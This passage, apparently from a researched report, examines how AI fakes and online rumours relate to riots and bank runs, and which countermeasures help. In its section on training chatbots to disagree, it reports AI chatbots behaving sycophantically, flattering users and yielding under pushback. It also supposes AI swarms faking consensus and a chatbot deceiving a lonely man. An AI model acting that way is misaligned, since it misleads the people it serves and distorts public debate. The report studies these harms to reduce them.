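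Other researchers doubt that the station mattered so much. In *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?*, Straus (2007) reports interviews with about 200 convicted perpetrators, few of whom named radio as their reason for taking part. More said that men had recruited them face to face. Straus adds that the most inflammatory broadcasts came after most of the killing. In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) objects to inferring the station's influence from where people could receive it, since many of them may not have listened.

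These objections weaken the estimate but don't refute it. A man recruited by his neighbour may never have heard the station, but the neighbour may have, which is one way a spillover could work. RTLM had also been broadcasting hostility towards Tutsi since 1993, before the genocide began. Even if the estimate is right, about 90% of the violence had other causes, including a government that organised much of it.

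Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in Germany between 2015 and 2017. When anti-refugee posts became more common on the Facebook page of the far-right party AfD, attacks rose more in towns where more people used that page. In weeks when the internet or Facebook failed, this link largely disappeared. That is good evidence that Facebook itself contributed, because if these towns had simply been more hostile to refugees already, an outage would not have changed that.

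However, an outage also stops people from arranging to meet, so part of the effect may have come from people organising attacks rather than reading posts. Facebook doesn't publish how many users each town has, so Müller and Schwarz estimated general use from the number of fans of a page about Nutella, the chocolate spread. They also measured hostile posts, many of which may have been true or were opinions. Their study shows that social media can contribute to violence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of false claims.

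### France, October 2026

In the autumn of 2026, French students protested about conditions in their schools, and others joined in to protest about the cost of living. On 17 October the protests turned into some of the worst violence in France for decades, according to The Straits Times' *Covert Russian network exploited French riots on social media, EU report says* (2026).

That evening Dominique Rizet, a police and justice consultant for the news channel BFMTV, told viewers that, according to a message from a police source, rioters had robbed a couple aged 80 in the Place de la République in Paris and left them almost naked. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) notes that the channel was already reporting looting and "scenes of chaos" when he spoke.

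A picture of the supposed victims appeared the same day. In *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*, Summers traces it to an Israeli account on X, whose team made it with ChatGPT. The post placed the couple near the presidential palace, not in the Place de la République. A flag identified the picture as AI content, but other users reposted it without saying it was AI-generated. The picture contains an invisible watermark that shows how it was made, and visible mistakes such as two figures sharing one pair of legs.

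EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026) reports that one post with the picture had more than 3 million views by 19 October, and that Paris prosecutors had no information to support the story. IsraelInfo's *Пожилая пара в нижнем белье* reports that right-wing politicians and bloggers in France, Israel and elsewhere had cited the picture.

Many other fakes did not involve AI. In *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, Lee and Summers identified a video of "looters" in France as a raid on a Nike shop in Los Angeles in November 2023. Another video, supposedly of people selling stolen goods on French streets, came from Madrid and had been posted with a correct description five days before the riots. But an AI-generated video of migrants hanging Palestinian and Jordanian flags on the Eiffel Tower had more than six million views on X.

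The order of events was as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| September | Students protest in France |
| 7 October | Fact-checkers debunk videos wrongly presented as showing these protests |
| 17 October | Protests turn into widespread riots; BFMTV airs the rumour about the couple; the AI picture appears |
| 18 October | Copies without an AI label spread |
| 19 October | One post passes 3 million views; fact-checkers debunk the picture |
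| 21 October | A Facebook post presents the Madrid vendors as selling French loot; President Macron complains about AI images |
| 7 November | Police fire tear gas at further protests in Paris |

The picture of the couple can't have started the riots, because it illustrated a rumour about the riots themselves. It also portrayed the rioters as cruel, so it was more likely to turn people against them than to recruit more rioters. That could affect later votes on immigration or policing, but it would be a different harm from the one on 17 October.

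The 7 October entry comes from Maldita.es' *No, esta imagen de una pareja de ancianos semidesnudos* (2026), a Spanish fact-check that links to the earlier one. The entry shows that some misattributed footage did circulate before the riots. To connect that footage to the violence, researchers would have to show that French protesters saw it. Fakes from October could likewise have influenced the November protests, though by then people were also reacting to real riots.

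Genuine footage may have done more to spread the violence. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Le Monde described livestreams of looting. In a threshold model, a livestream could draw people in by showing them how many others are already rioting. It also shows them where to go.

An internal EU assessment covering 7 to 21 October found that a covert Russian network called Operation Overload had spread videos impersonating Western news outlets. Some of the videos falsely claimed that migrants had raped protesters or that terrorist attacks were imminent. The assessment called the campaign "the opportunistic exploitation of unrest" but found no evidence that Russia or anyone else had instigated or escalated the protests.

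The French foreign ministry counted views of the ten most popular posts about the unrest from each of three groups between 16 and 18 October. Posts from pro-Russian accounts had 2.8 million views, those from Israeli officials, media and influencers had more than 35 million, and those from accounts linked to Donald Trump's MAGA movement had more than 49 million. The covert network therefore got far fewer views than people who posted under their own names, and the MAGA group had about 17 times as many as the pro-Russian one. Not all of these posts were false, and the counts don't show how many of the viewers were in France. Reuters, which saw both assessments, couldn't independently verify their claims.

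### A false name in Southport

The 2024 UK riots offer stronger evidence that a falsehood contributed to violence, but the main falsehood was a short written claim. On 29 July a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, a seaside town in north-west England. Within hours, social media posts gave the attacker a false name, Ali Al-Shakati, and called him an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. Channel3Now, a website that made money from crime stories, repeated the name. The attacker was actually born in Cardiff. The next evening a crowd attacked Southport's mosque, and over the following week riots broke out in towns across England and in Belfast.

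In this case, the false claim came before the violence, and the rioters' targets fitted it. Attacking a mosque made sense only to people who thought Muslims were somehow to blame, so many in the crowd had probably heard the claim or assumed something similar.

The later riots are harder to explain this way. On 1 August a judge allowed the press to publish the attacker's real name, yet three days later crowds tried to burn hotels housing asylum seekers in Rotherham and Tamworth. Either the correction hadn't reached these people, or they came because of a hostility to immigration that didn't depend on who the killer was. A study like the German one, comparing similar towns with more and less exposure to the false name, could help separate these explanations.

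AI-made pictures circulated during the riots, including one of men in Muslim dress menacing a child in a Union Jack T-shirt. But anyone could have typed the false name without AI, so a better image generator would hardly have made the rumour more dangerous. The rumour spread in the hours when police had released little about the attacker and people badly wanted to know who he was.

*AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, assessed 112 false or misleading items of AI content that appeared between January 2025 and March 2026 and had tens of millions of views in total. Full Fact judged that 46 items (41%) had substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, ranging from financial scams to social unrest, and that the other 66 had very limited potential or none. These judgements are about what each item could do, so they can help a regulator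 decide what to watch but don't show how many riots AI has caused. Full Fact doesn't claim that its sample is representative.

### Protests that never took place

A fake video of a protest might persuade people to join a movement by making it look bigger than it is. In September 2026, many AI-generated videos of far-right protests across Europe appeared on TikTok. Experts said the videos were meant to "amplify societal polarisation", according to Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026).

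These videos appeared about three weeks before the French riots, but the protests grew out of complaints about schools and living costs. There is no obvious reason why videos of a fake far-right march would have led students to protest. A better test of their effect would be whether more people attended real far-right marches in places where more people watched the videos.

AI videos of protests might draw people onto the streets even if their makers don't intend it. Maldita.es' *TikTok is financing polarization in Europe and elsewhere* (2026) found 550 TikTok accounts that had posted more than 5,800 AI videos of supposed protests connected to 18 countries. The accounts' owners used the videos to gain followers, then sold the accounts or collected payments from TikTok. The videos had over 89 million views in total, or about 15,000 each. One caption read "Today Protest In London", according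 to Maldita.es' *TikTok polarization industry* (2026). A viewer who believed it might have gone out to look for the march.

A campaign in Moldova aimed to bring people onto the streets. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) describes accounts that tagged well-known local influencers in their early posts. Some of these influencers then uploaded similar material, which is evidence that the message spread from fake accounts to real people. Laboratory experiments rarely observe this step. The accounts attracted 26.3 million likes, comments and other reactions, though not all of their videos concerned protests. That is roughly 11 reactions for each of Moldova's 2.4 million or so residents, but many must have come from the same people, from abroad or from automated accounts. The total also doesn't show whether anyone joined a demonstration.

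People also spread misinformation about real protests. After a far-right rally in London drew up to 150,000 people in September 2025, posts used misleading images to claim that similar protests were spreading across Europe, Jones (2025) reported. Real footage can mislead in the same way. In April 2026, viral posts presented a December 2022 video of Paris after a riot as new, according to Euronews (2026).

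### The minister's house in Indonesia

In August 2025 a video appeared to show Indonesia's finance minister, Sri Mulyani Indrawati, calling teachers a burden on the state. She said on 19 August that it was a deepfake based on a speech she had given at a university in Bandung. On 31 August, during nationwide riots, looters ransacked her house near Jakarta.

Of the cases here, this is the one where an AI fake most plausibly influenced a violent act. The fake appeared well before the looting, and many Indonesians had seen it. The looters chose the home of the person it was about, which makes a coincidence less likely than if they had attacked a random shop.

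But the riots had other causes. Indonesians were furious that members of parliament received a housing allowance of 50 million rupiah a month (about $3,000), many times what most workers earned. On 28 August a police vehicle ran over and killed Affan Kurniawan, a young motorcycle taxi driver, and the protests grew much larger. The same weekend looters also attacked the homes of several politicians. One of them, Ahmad Sahroni, really had called people who wanted to dissolve parliament the stupidest in the world.

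The minister had also caused offence with her real speech, in which she asked whether the state should bear the whole cost of paying teachers or the public should contribute. A correctly captioned clip of that speech could have made her a target too. The fake may therefore have influenced where looters went without causing the looting. A threshold model can't represent this effect because it predicts how many people join a riot, not which targets they choose.

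### Denying what really happened

AI can also help people escape blame for real violence. In 2019 the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron described a "liar's dividend", the benefit of dismissing real evidence as fake. Such a claim becomes more believable as people learn that convincing fakes exist. A police officer filmed hitting a protester could say that the video was AI-generated and leave the witness to prove otherwise.

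Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling true stories misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 Americans learned about real political scandals and then read an invented response from the politician involved. Politicians who called the story misinformation got more support than those who apologised or said nothing. The false claim worked against written reports but mostly failed when participants saw the scandal on video. The experiments took place before anyone with a phone could make a convincing fake video, so the claim may work better against video now.

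Other experiments suggest that fakes, and warnings about them, can lead people to doubt genuine material. For *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions left more people uncertain than persuaded, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve real videos but no better at spotting fake ones.

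A simple calculation shows how much genuine evidence this could cost. Suppose 100 clips of a riot are circulating, of which 90 are real and 10 are fake:

| Viewer | Fake clips rejected | Real clips rejected | Share of rejected clips that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary viewer, who rejects 70% of fakes and 10% of real clips | 7 | 9 | 56% |
| Warier viewer, who rejects 80% of fakes and 30% of real clips | 8 | 27 | 77% |

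The warier viewer catches one more fake but also rejects 18 more real clips. As long as most footage is genuine, even a small increase in suspicion mainly leads people to reject real clips.

President Macron's comments on the French riots could have had this effect. On 21 October he said people had seen "AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France". According to ABC News' *Macron blasts 'stupid' claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026), he didn't specify which images he meant or how he knew they were false.

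Macron was right that such images existed, since the picture of the couple is one. There is no evidence that he dismissed a genuine recording, so his remark was not itself an example of the liar's dividend. But a listener could apply it to any clip. A shopkeeper with real footage of looters, for example, might show it to people who had heard the president say such pictures were fake. Popular AI suggests that an official who makes such a claim should name the clip, explain how to check it and correct the claim if it turns out to be wrong.

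Fakes can also discredit a story that might be true. An elderly couple could still have been robbed that night, even though the picture of the couple was made with ChatGPT. Prosecutors had no report of such a robbery, which is better evidence against the story. People who remember the fake would now be less likely to believe a stranger who really had been robbed in the Place de la République.

Suspicion of AI can add to political instability even if no one has used AI. In late 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, was recovering from a stroke abroad, and his government released a New Year video to show he was well. He looked stiff and odd, and opponents suggested the video was a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup and cited the address as a reason to doubt that he could govern. Experts who examined the video found no sign of manipulation. Bongo did look ill, so the soldiers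 might have doubted him even if they thought the video was real, and we don't know whether the deepfake theory made any difference.

### Rumours and bank runs

A bank run is a useful comparison because people act alone, usually on their phones, and don't have to risk arrest. Banks keep only part of their deposits in cash or assets they can sell quickly, so even a healthy bank can fail if too many customers withdraw money at once. Diamond and Dybvig showed in a 1983 model that this can make a run self-fulfilling. A customer who knows that a video of the bank's "bankrupt" chief executive is fake may still withdraw her savings because she expects others to believe it.

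The best-known research on AI and bank runs is a British study from early 2025 by Say No to Disinfo, a campaign group, and the communications firm Fenimore Harper. They used AI to create false claims that a bank was in trouble and showed examples to 500 bank customers. About a third said they would be extremely likely to move their money after seeing such content, and another 27% said somewhat likely. The researchers estimated that every £10 spent on advertising the claims could move up to £1 million in deposits.

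These are survey answers, and moving money takes more effort than saying you would. If only one in twenty of those who said they were likely to move their money did so, about 3% of the customers who saw the claim would leave, instead of 60%. Most would also have less to fear than the survey suggests, because Britain guarantees ordinary deposits up to a limit above most people's savings. The £1 million figure depends on people doing what they said they would, and no one has checked it against an actual withdrawal.

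Past bank runs show that rumours can prompt large withdrawals without AI. In June 2014, a week after Bulgaria's central bank had taken control of one large bank, emails and text messages spread rumours about another, First Investment Bank. Customers withdrew 800 million leva (about €400 million) within hours. The rumours probably worked because the other bank really had just collapsed, so an AI-made rumour might have much less effect in calmer times.

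Social media can also speed up a run on a bank that really is weak. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed it the next day. In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023), Cookson, Fox and colleagues found that other American banks lost more stock market value in the same period if Twitter users had already been discussing them more. This held when the team accounted for the banks' losses on investments and their uninsured deposits. But the worries about Silicon Valley Bank were justified, because it had just sold investments at a loss of $1.8 billion and more than 90% of its deposits were uninsured.

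The clearest market reaction to an AI fake so far was small. In May 2023, an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 0.3% before recovering within minutes. Traders had good reason to sell before checking the story, because they could buy the shares back once officials had denied it. A fake that caused a bank run could do more lasting harm, because the bank might run out of cash and fail before depositors returned their money.

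Bank runs should be easier to study than riots because banks record the time of every withdrawal. After a false rumour, a bank could compare minute-by-minute withdrawals by customers who were likely to have seen it with those by similar customers who weren't. If someone had paid to spread the claim only in some towns, advertising records would help. But banks have little incentive to publish the results, because a report on how easily customers panicked might worry those who stayed.

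## Which countermeasures work?

Countermeasures can act at several points. To keep a false rumour from starting a bank run, an AI system can decline to write it, readers can check it, a platform can slow its spread, or the law can deter its author. Some countermeasures fix particular faults. Training has made some chatbots less sycophantic, and once a correction written by users appears on a misleading post, reposting falls by roughly half. Telling people that an AI system wrote a message does little to weaken its effect. No trial has shown that any of these measures prevents unrest.

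### Training chatbots to disagree

Developers can reduce sycophancy by rewarding different answers during post-training. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how the company did this. An automatic grader examined about 38,000 conversations in which people had asked Claude what to do in their own lives. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back.

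The team then wrote artificial relationship problems that reproduced this pressure, for example by having a user supply a lot of one-sided detail. Claude gave two answers to each problem, and a second copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. After training that included these exercises, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it was less sycophantic on other subjects too.

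Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the exercises, because many things change between models. The test also used conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. That makes it hard, but it may favour a new model, which won't necessarily fail on the same conversations.

Other measurements are less consistent. OpenAI reported a large fall in sycophancy when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. But *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that sycophancy rose and then fell, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no overall trend.

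| Models compared | Change in sycophancy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5, early live traffic | Down 69% for free users and 75% for paying users |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, relationship advice | Down by about half |
| Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, average score | 1.43, then 1.83, then 1.48 |
| 102 models from 17 companies, since 2024 | No significant trend |

The first two rows come from companies evaluating their own products. The last row measures only how many of a chatbot's arguments support the user's initial leaning, so a chatbot could improve on other measures, such as flattery, without improving on this one.

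Changing how people rate answers probably won't eliminate sycophancy. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the model families it measured were already sycophantic before post-training, which then raised or lowered the level. It also describes a quicker way for auditors to find questions that make a model give in to pressure. For one open model, Tülu-3 70B, researchers used the version from the preceding training stage to predict which questions would have this effect. The final model gave in on 90% of the questions they picked, compared with 50% when they used a related model to pick them.

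Users don't always welcome a less agreeable chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, some people complained that the new model seemed stiff and robotic, according to Surge AI, a company that evaluates models. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. But the two models differed in many ways, so the complaints don't show that people missed GPT-4o's flattery.

In Naveed and Fain's experiments, a simple instruction to put accuracy first cut a model's rate of agreement with users' stated views from 71.7% to 54.8% on one test. Users trusted this version less than the default, even though it was more accurate under pressure. They were also more likely to lose confidence in their opinions after discussing policy with it. That may be a benefit if they had been too confident, but it is not an obvious selling point for a company.

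Two studies suggest that companies could reduce sycophancy without losing customers. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between chatbots, those who picked the sycophantic one tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A chatbot that restates a user's problem well before disagreeing might therefore keep many of these users. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o, which suggests that a company can make its chatbot more popular without making it more sycophantic.

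### Company limits on manipulation

Some AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities and the precautions a model needs once it has one of those abilities. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The company removed persuasion from the list in April 2025.

According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say which of these tests persuasion failed, though experiments have shown that persuasion is measurable. It most likely failed the last test, because most persuasive effects fade within months and people can be corrected. But a country can't easily rerun an election if voters learn a week later that they were deceived.

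OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures apply to every model, whereas the framework can stop the release of a particular one. The *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out the rules for behaviour, acknowledges that OpenAI's public models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

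Critics disagreed about what the change meant. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now leave persuasion to society and regulators, or to its own usage rules. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the company had not even kept persuasion as a research topic.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, though because of its models' hacking abilities rather than persuasion (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still cited the April 2025 version, which leaves out persuasion.

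By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps the threshold but describes it as "exploratory". A model reaches it if the model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale.

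Before releasing such a model to the public, Google's staff would have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough. An internal body would then have to accept it. The company recommends only moderate protection against model theft because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

Google DeepMind (2026) tests whether a model is close to the threshold by randomly assigning people to an AI system told to steer them, one given no explicit instruction to do so, or material that involves no AI, and then comparing their attitudes and behaviour. This is a sound way to measure manipulation, but the threshold is not numerical, so Google must decide how large a shift counts as "substantial". Google may also consider whether rivals already offer a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards, which would make its own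 release seem less harmful. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

### Making the user think first

One countermeasure is a chatbot that asks users questions before it answers theirs. In an experiment with 94 university students, those whose chatbot used Socratic questioning got higher marks on their research projects and scored higher on reflective thinking than those with an ordinary chatbot. In another trial, prompts that drew people's attention to their own thinking led them to explore more widely during AI-assisted searches. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reviews both trials and others like them.

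These results fit the mathematics experiments in which students who received hints kept up with the control group. But answering a chatbot's questions takes effort. A student writing a thesis may accept ten minutes of them, but a traveller who wants a train time won't, and a commercial chatbot that required users to answer them would lose users to one that didn't.

Some designers ask users to commit to a position before the AI shows them counterarguments. This could make people more reluctant to change their minds, though it didn't in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where everyone stated a leaning first.

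Ghosh and colleagues want chatbots to show several characters at once, such as a sceptic, an optimist and a fact-checker, so that users have to weigh the answers themselves. Few researchers have tried such designs on real users. In one study that Ghosh and colleagues reviewed, a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did, so a badly balanced panel could increase conformity. The characters would also usually run on one model and share its errors, so their agreement would be weak evidence that an answer is correct.

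Chatbots could also challenge people's expectations of their opponents, or follow an instruction to argue only from accurate facts. Both worked in the experiments described earlier, but the first relied on a chatbot pretending to belong to a party.

### Saying that the speaker is an AI

Disclosure rules are based on the assumption that people will be more careful if they know a machine is addressing them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested this with messages about public policy. On average the messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points, and labelling the author as an AI made no significant difference. Among readers who saw no label, only 31% thought an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a person had, so prior knowledge doesn't explain the result.

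The result matches the experiments in which voters knew that a chatbot was trying to persuade them. If people are persuaded mostly by factual claims, this is unsurprising, because a label doesn't change those claims. Disclosing who paid for a message might have more effect, because people do resist a model they suspect of political bias.

Disclosure can still be worth requiring because it takes little effort and gives people the chance to leave. Reddit users who argued with an AI posing as a trauma counsellor could have left the conversation if they had known what it was. But legislators shouldn't expect disclosure to protect people who continue talking to an AI.

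### Labels and provenance records

Companies use two main methods to show where a picture or video came from. A provenance record is a signed note attached to the file, stating which camera or program made it and what edits followed. The most common standard for these records is C2PA. If someone alters the record, the signature no longer matches. An invisible watermark is a pattern in the image itself, which software can detect even if someone has removed the provenance record.

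Provenance records and watermarks can both prove that a cooperating company's tool made a picture, but their absence doesn't show how a picture was made. A screenshot discards the provenance record, and a freely downloadable model may add no watermark. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a marked AI video to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told users that it was artificial, in a description they had to open. The news site Indicator posted 516 AI-made items on several platforms that autumn, and the platforms labelled about 30% of them. The watermark in the fake picture of the French couple helped fact-checkers only after the picture had spread.

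Even when a label appears, it may not undo the content's effect. In experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime. Many still relied on the confession when judging guilt, even if they had been warned that this specific video was fake and believed the warning.

Labels can also affect the posts around them. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed people false headlines and asked which they would consider sharing:

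| False headlines | Share people would consider sharing |
|---|---|
| No headlines carry warnings | 29.8% |
| Some carry warnings: headlines with one | 16.1% |
| Some carry warnings: headlines without one | 36.2% |

In one experiment, people shared 16.1 per cent of false headlines that carried a warning and 36.2 per cent of those that didn't, compared with 29.8 per cent when no headlines carried warnings. People seem to have assumed that headlines without a warning had passed a check. If these rates held at any level of coverage, warnings would reduce the overall sharing of false headlines only if they covered more than about 32 per cent of them. A platform that flagged one false headline in five would therefore increase sharing of false headlines. Marking true headlines as true as well removed the problem, but someone then has to check those too.

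Labelling content as AI-made has a different drawback, because it can make people doubt accurate information. In two experiments with 4,976 people in Britain and the United States, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that the label "AI-generated" made people doubt headlines whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. A newspaper that discloses its use of an AI translation tool may therefore be trusted less than a rival that uses one without saying so.

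### Notes written by users

X lets volunteers attach corrections, called Community Notes, to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each proposed note. A simple majority would let the larger political camp decide, so X looks for notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful. Meta has adopted a similar system in the United States.

X's Community Notes predicts each rating as μ + *u* + *n* + *fg*. μ is the average rating, *u* is how generous the rater is, and *f* and *g* place the rater and the note on a scale of opinion that the software infers from past ratings. *n* is the note's appeal to raters across that scale, after accounting for the other terms. X generally shows a note if *n* is at least 0.40.

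Suppose μ is 0.2, *u* is 0, and left-wing and right-wing raters have *f* values of 1 and −1. The first of two notes appeals to 90% of the left and 10% of the right, which gives *n* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.4. The second appeals to 65% of both, which gives *n* = 0.45 and *g* = 0. If four in five raters are left-wing, the first note appeals to 74% of all raters and the second to 65%. The first would win an ordinary vote, but only the second appears.

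Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated how notes affect reposting by comparing posts that received notes with similar posts that did not. Notes reduced reposts by about 46% after they appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life. This implies that roughly three-quarters of the reposting happened before the note appeared.

More than 90% of proposed Community Notes on X never appear, according to the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas. If one misleading post in ten got a note, and each note cut that post's reposts by 12%, reposts of misleading content would fall by about 1%. That may be why an earlier study by Chuai and colleagues found no clear fall in engagement with misleading posts when X expanded the feature.

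Publishing Community Notes faster would help most, and X now lets AI systems draft notes for people to rate. But a note still needs agreement between raters from opposing camps, which takes longest on the most divisive subjects. A swarm of AI accounts could also try to fake that agreement by posing as raters from both sides.

### Fake accounts and proof of personhood

Platforms look for coordinated accounts by searching for unlikely similarities between them, but AI swarms could largely avoid such similarities. Schroeder and colleagues therefore argue for continuous monitoring of how accounts behave together. This monitoring would have to be very accurate.

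Suppose a million accounts discuss an election and 10,000 of them are fake. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the real accounts will flag 9,000 fake accounts and 19,800 real ones. If the platform suspended all the flagged accounts, more than two-thirds of them would be real. It could instead ask flagged users to prove they are human, but then it needs a way for them to do so.

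Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose "personhood credentials" as a defence against swarms of fake accounts. An organisation such as a government office checks that someone is a real person and gives her a single digital credential. She can then use her phone to prove to a website that she holds one, without revealing her name or letting different sites link her accounts. The operator of a swarm would need a separate credential for every account.

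People could still rent out their credentials. If 10,000 people each accepted £20, an operator could rent their verified accounts for £200,000, which is a serious cost for a prankster but trivial for a state. The credential also can't show who wrote a post, since its holder may paste in AI-generated text. And people without documents or a suitable phone might be shut out of online discussion.

South Korea tried a cruder version in 2007, when it began requiring large websites to verify commenters' identities with their national registration numbers. The country's communications regulator found that malicious comments fell only from 13.9% to 13.0% of the total. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of 35 million users of two popular services, and the following year the Constitutional Court struck down the law for restricting free speech. The law was aimed at abuse rather than bots, so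 it doesn't show that credentials would fail against swarms, but it does show the risk of requiring websites to store people's identities.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

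The wording would cover a chatbot that lied to a lonely man until he handed over his savings. It would be much harder to apply to a chatbot that used a mix of true and false claims to shift a million voters by two points, because a prosecutor would struggle to show which voters it had harmed.

The Act also requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI systems, unless this is obvious. Companies that generate synthetic media must mark it in a form that software can detect, and those who publish deepfakes must disclose them, with lighter rules for art and satire. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs disclosure only if no person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. After amendments in 2026, the dates are:

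| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes; the European Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks from generators already on the market before August 2026 |

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. Under the code, makers of the most powerful models must assess four risks, which are harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI signed it, and so agreed to assess manipulation for European regulators even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion. Google and Anthropic also signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and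 Meta refused.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require providers to add visible labels to AI-made content that could mislead people, and hidden labels to the file's metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden label and tell users that an item is AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected of being AI-made. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. These records make fakes easier to trace, but they would also make it easier to trace a dissident's satirical video.

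In the United States, most such laws come from the states. California requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as artificial if a reasonable person might mistake them for a human, and to remind children every three hours. More than half the states regulate deepfakes in elections. But in 2025 a federal judge struck down two Californian election laws, one because it conflicted with federal protection for platforms and the other because it restricted free speech. The man who challenged them had made a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice.

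These laws are too new to have a measured effect on what people believe, and regulators first need to know what chatbots tell people. Badouard (2026), in *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter*, writes that regulators in France and the rest of Europe are recruiting data specialists to develop new audits. France votes in the first round of its presidential election on 18 April 2027. Badouard is concerned about what a chatbot tells someone after months of conversation, which an audit using only new accounts would miss.

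### Who decides what is accurate?

Many of these measures let someone decide what is true, and that person can be wrong. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, when the US government was treating a laboratory leak as a serious possibility. The same mistake in the instructions of a chatbot with a billion users would be harder to notice, because no posts would be deleted.

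A government could also use a rule against "manipulation" to silence its critics. That risk is smaller for measures that don't depend on judging content, such as provenance records, audits that anyone can repeat, or a requirement that chatbots disclose who funds them. Community Notes divides the power to judge posts among many raters, but X's owner still controls the formula that decides which notes appear.

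Another objection is that campaigns against misinformation damage trust in information generally. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage about misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false claims, but also in true ones.

As with suspicion of riot footage, whether a campaign against false stories does more good than harm depends on how much of what people see is false. If 95 of every 100 stories are true, and each mistake counts equally, a campaign that lowers belief in false stories by ten percentage points does more harm than good once it lowers belief in true ones by more than about half a point. But believing a fake cure can kill someone, while doubting a true report about a football transfer does no harm, so warnings about specific, dangerous falsehoods are easier to justify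 than general advice to be suspicious. A county election office may do more good by publishing its deadlines where chatbots can find them than by giving such general advice.
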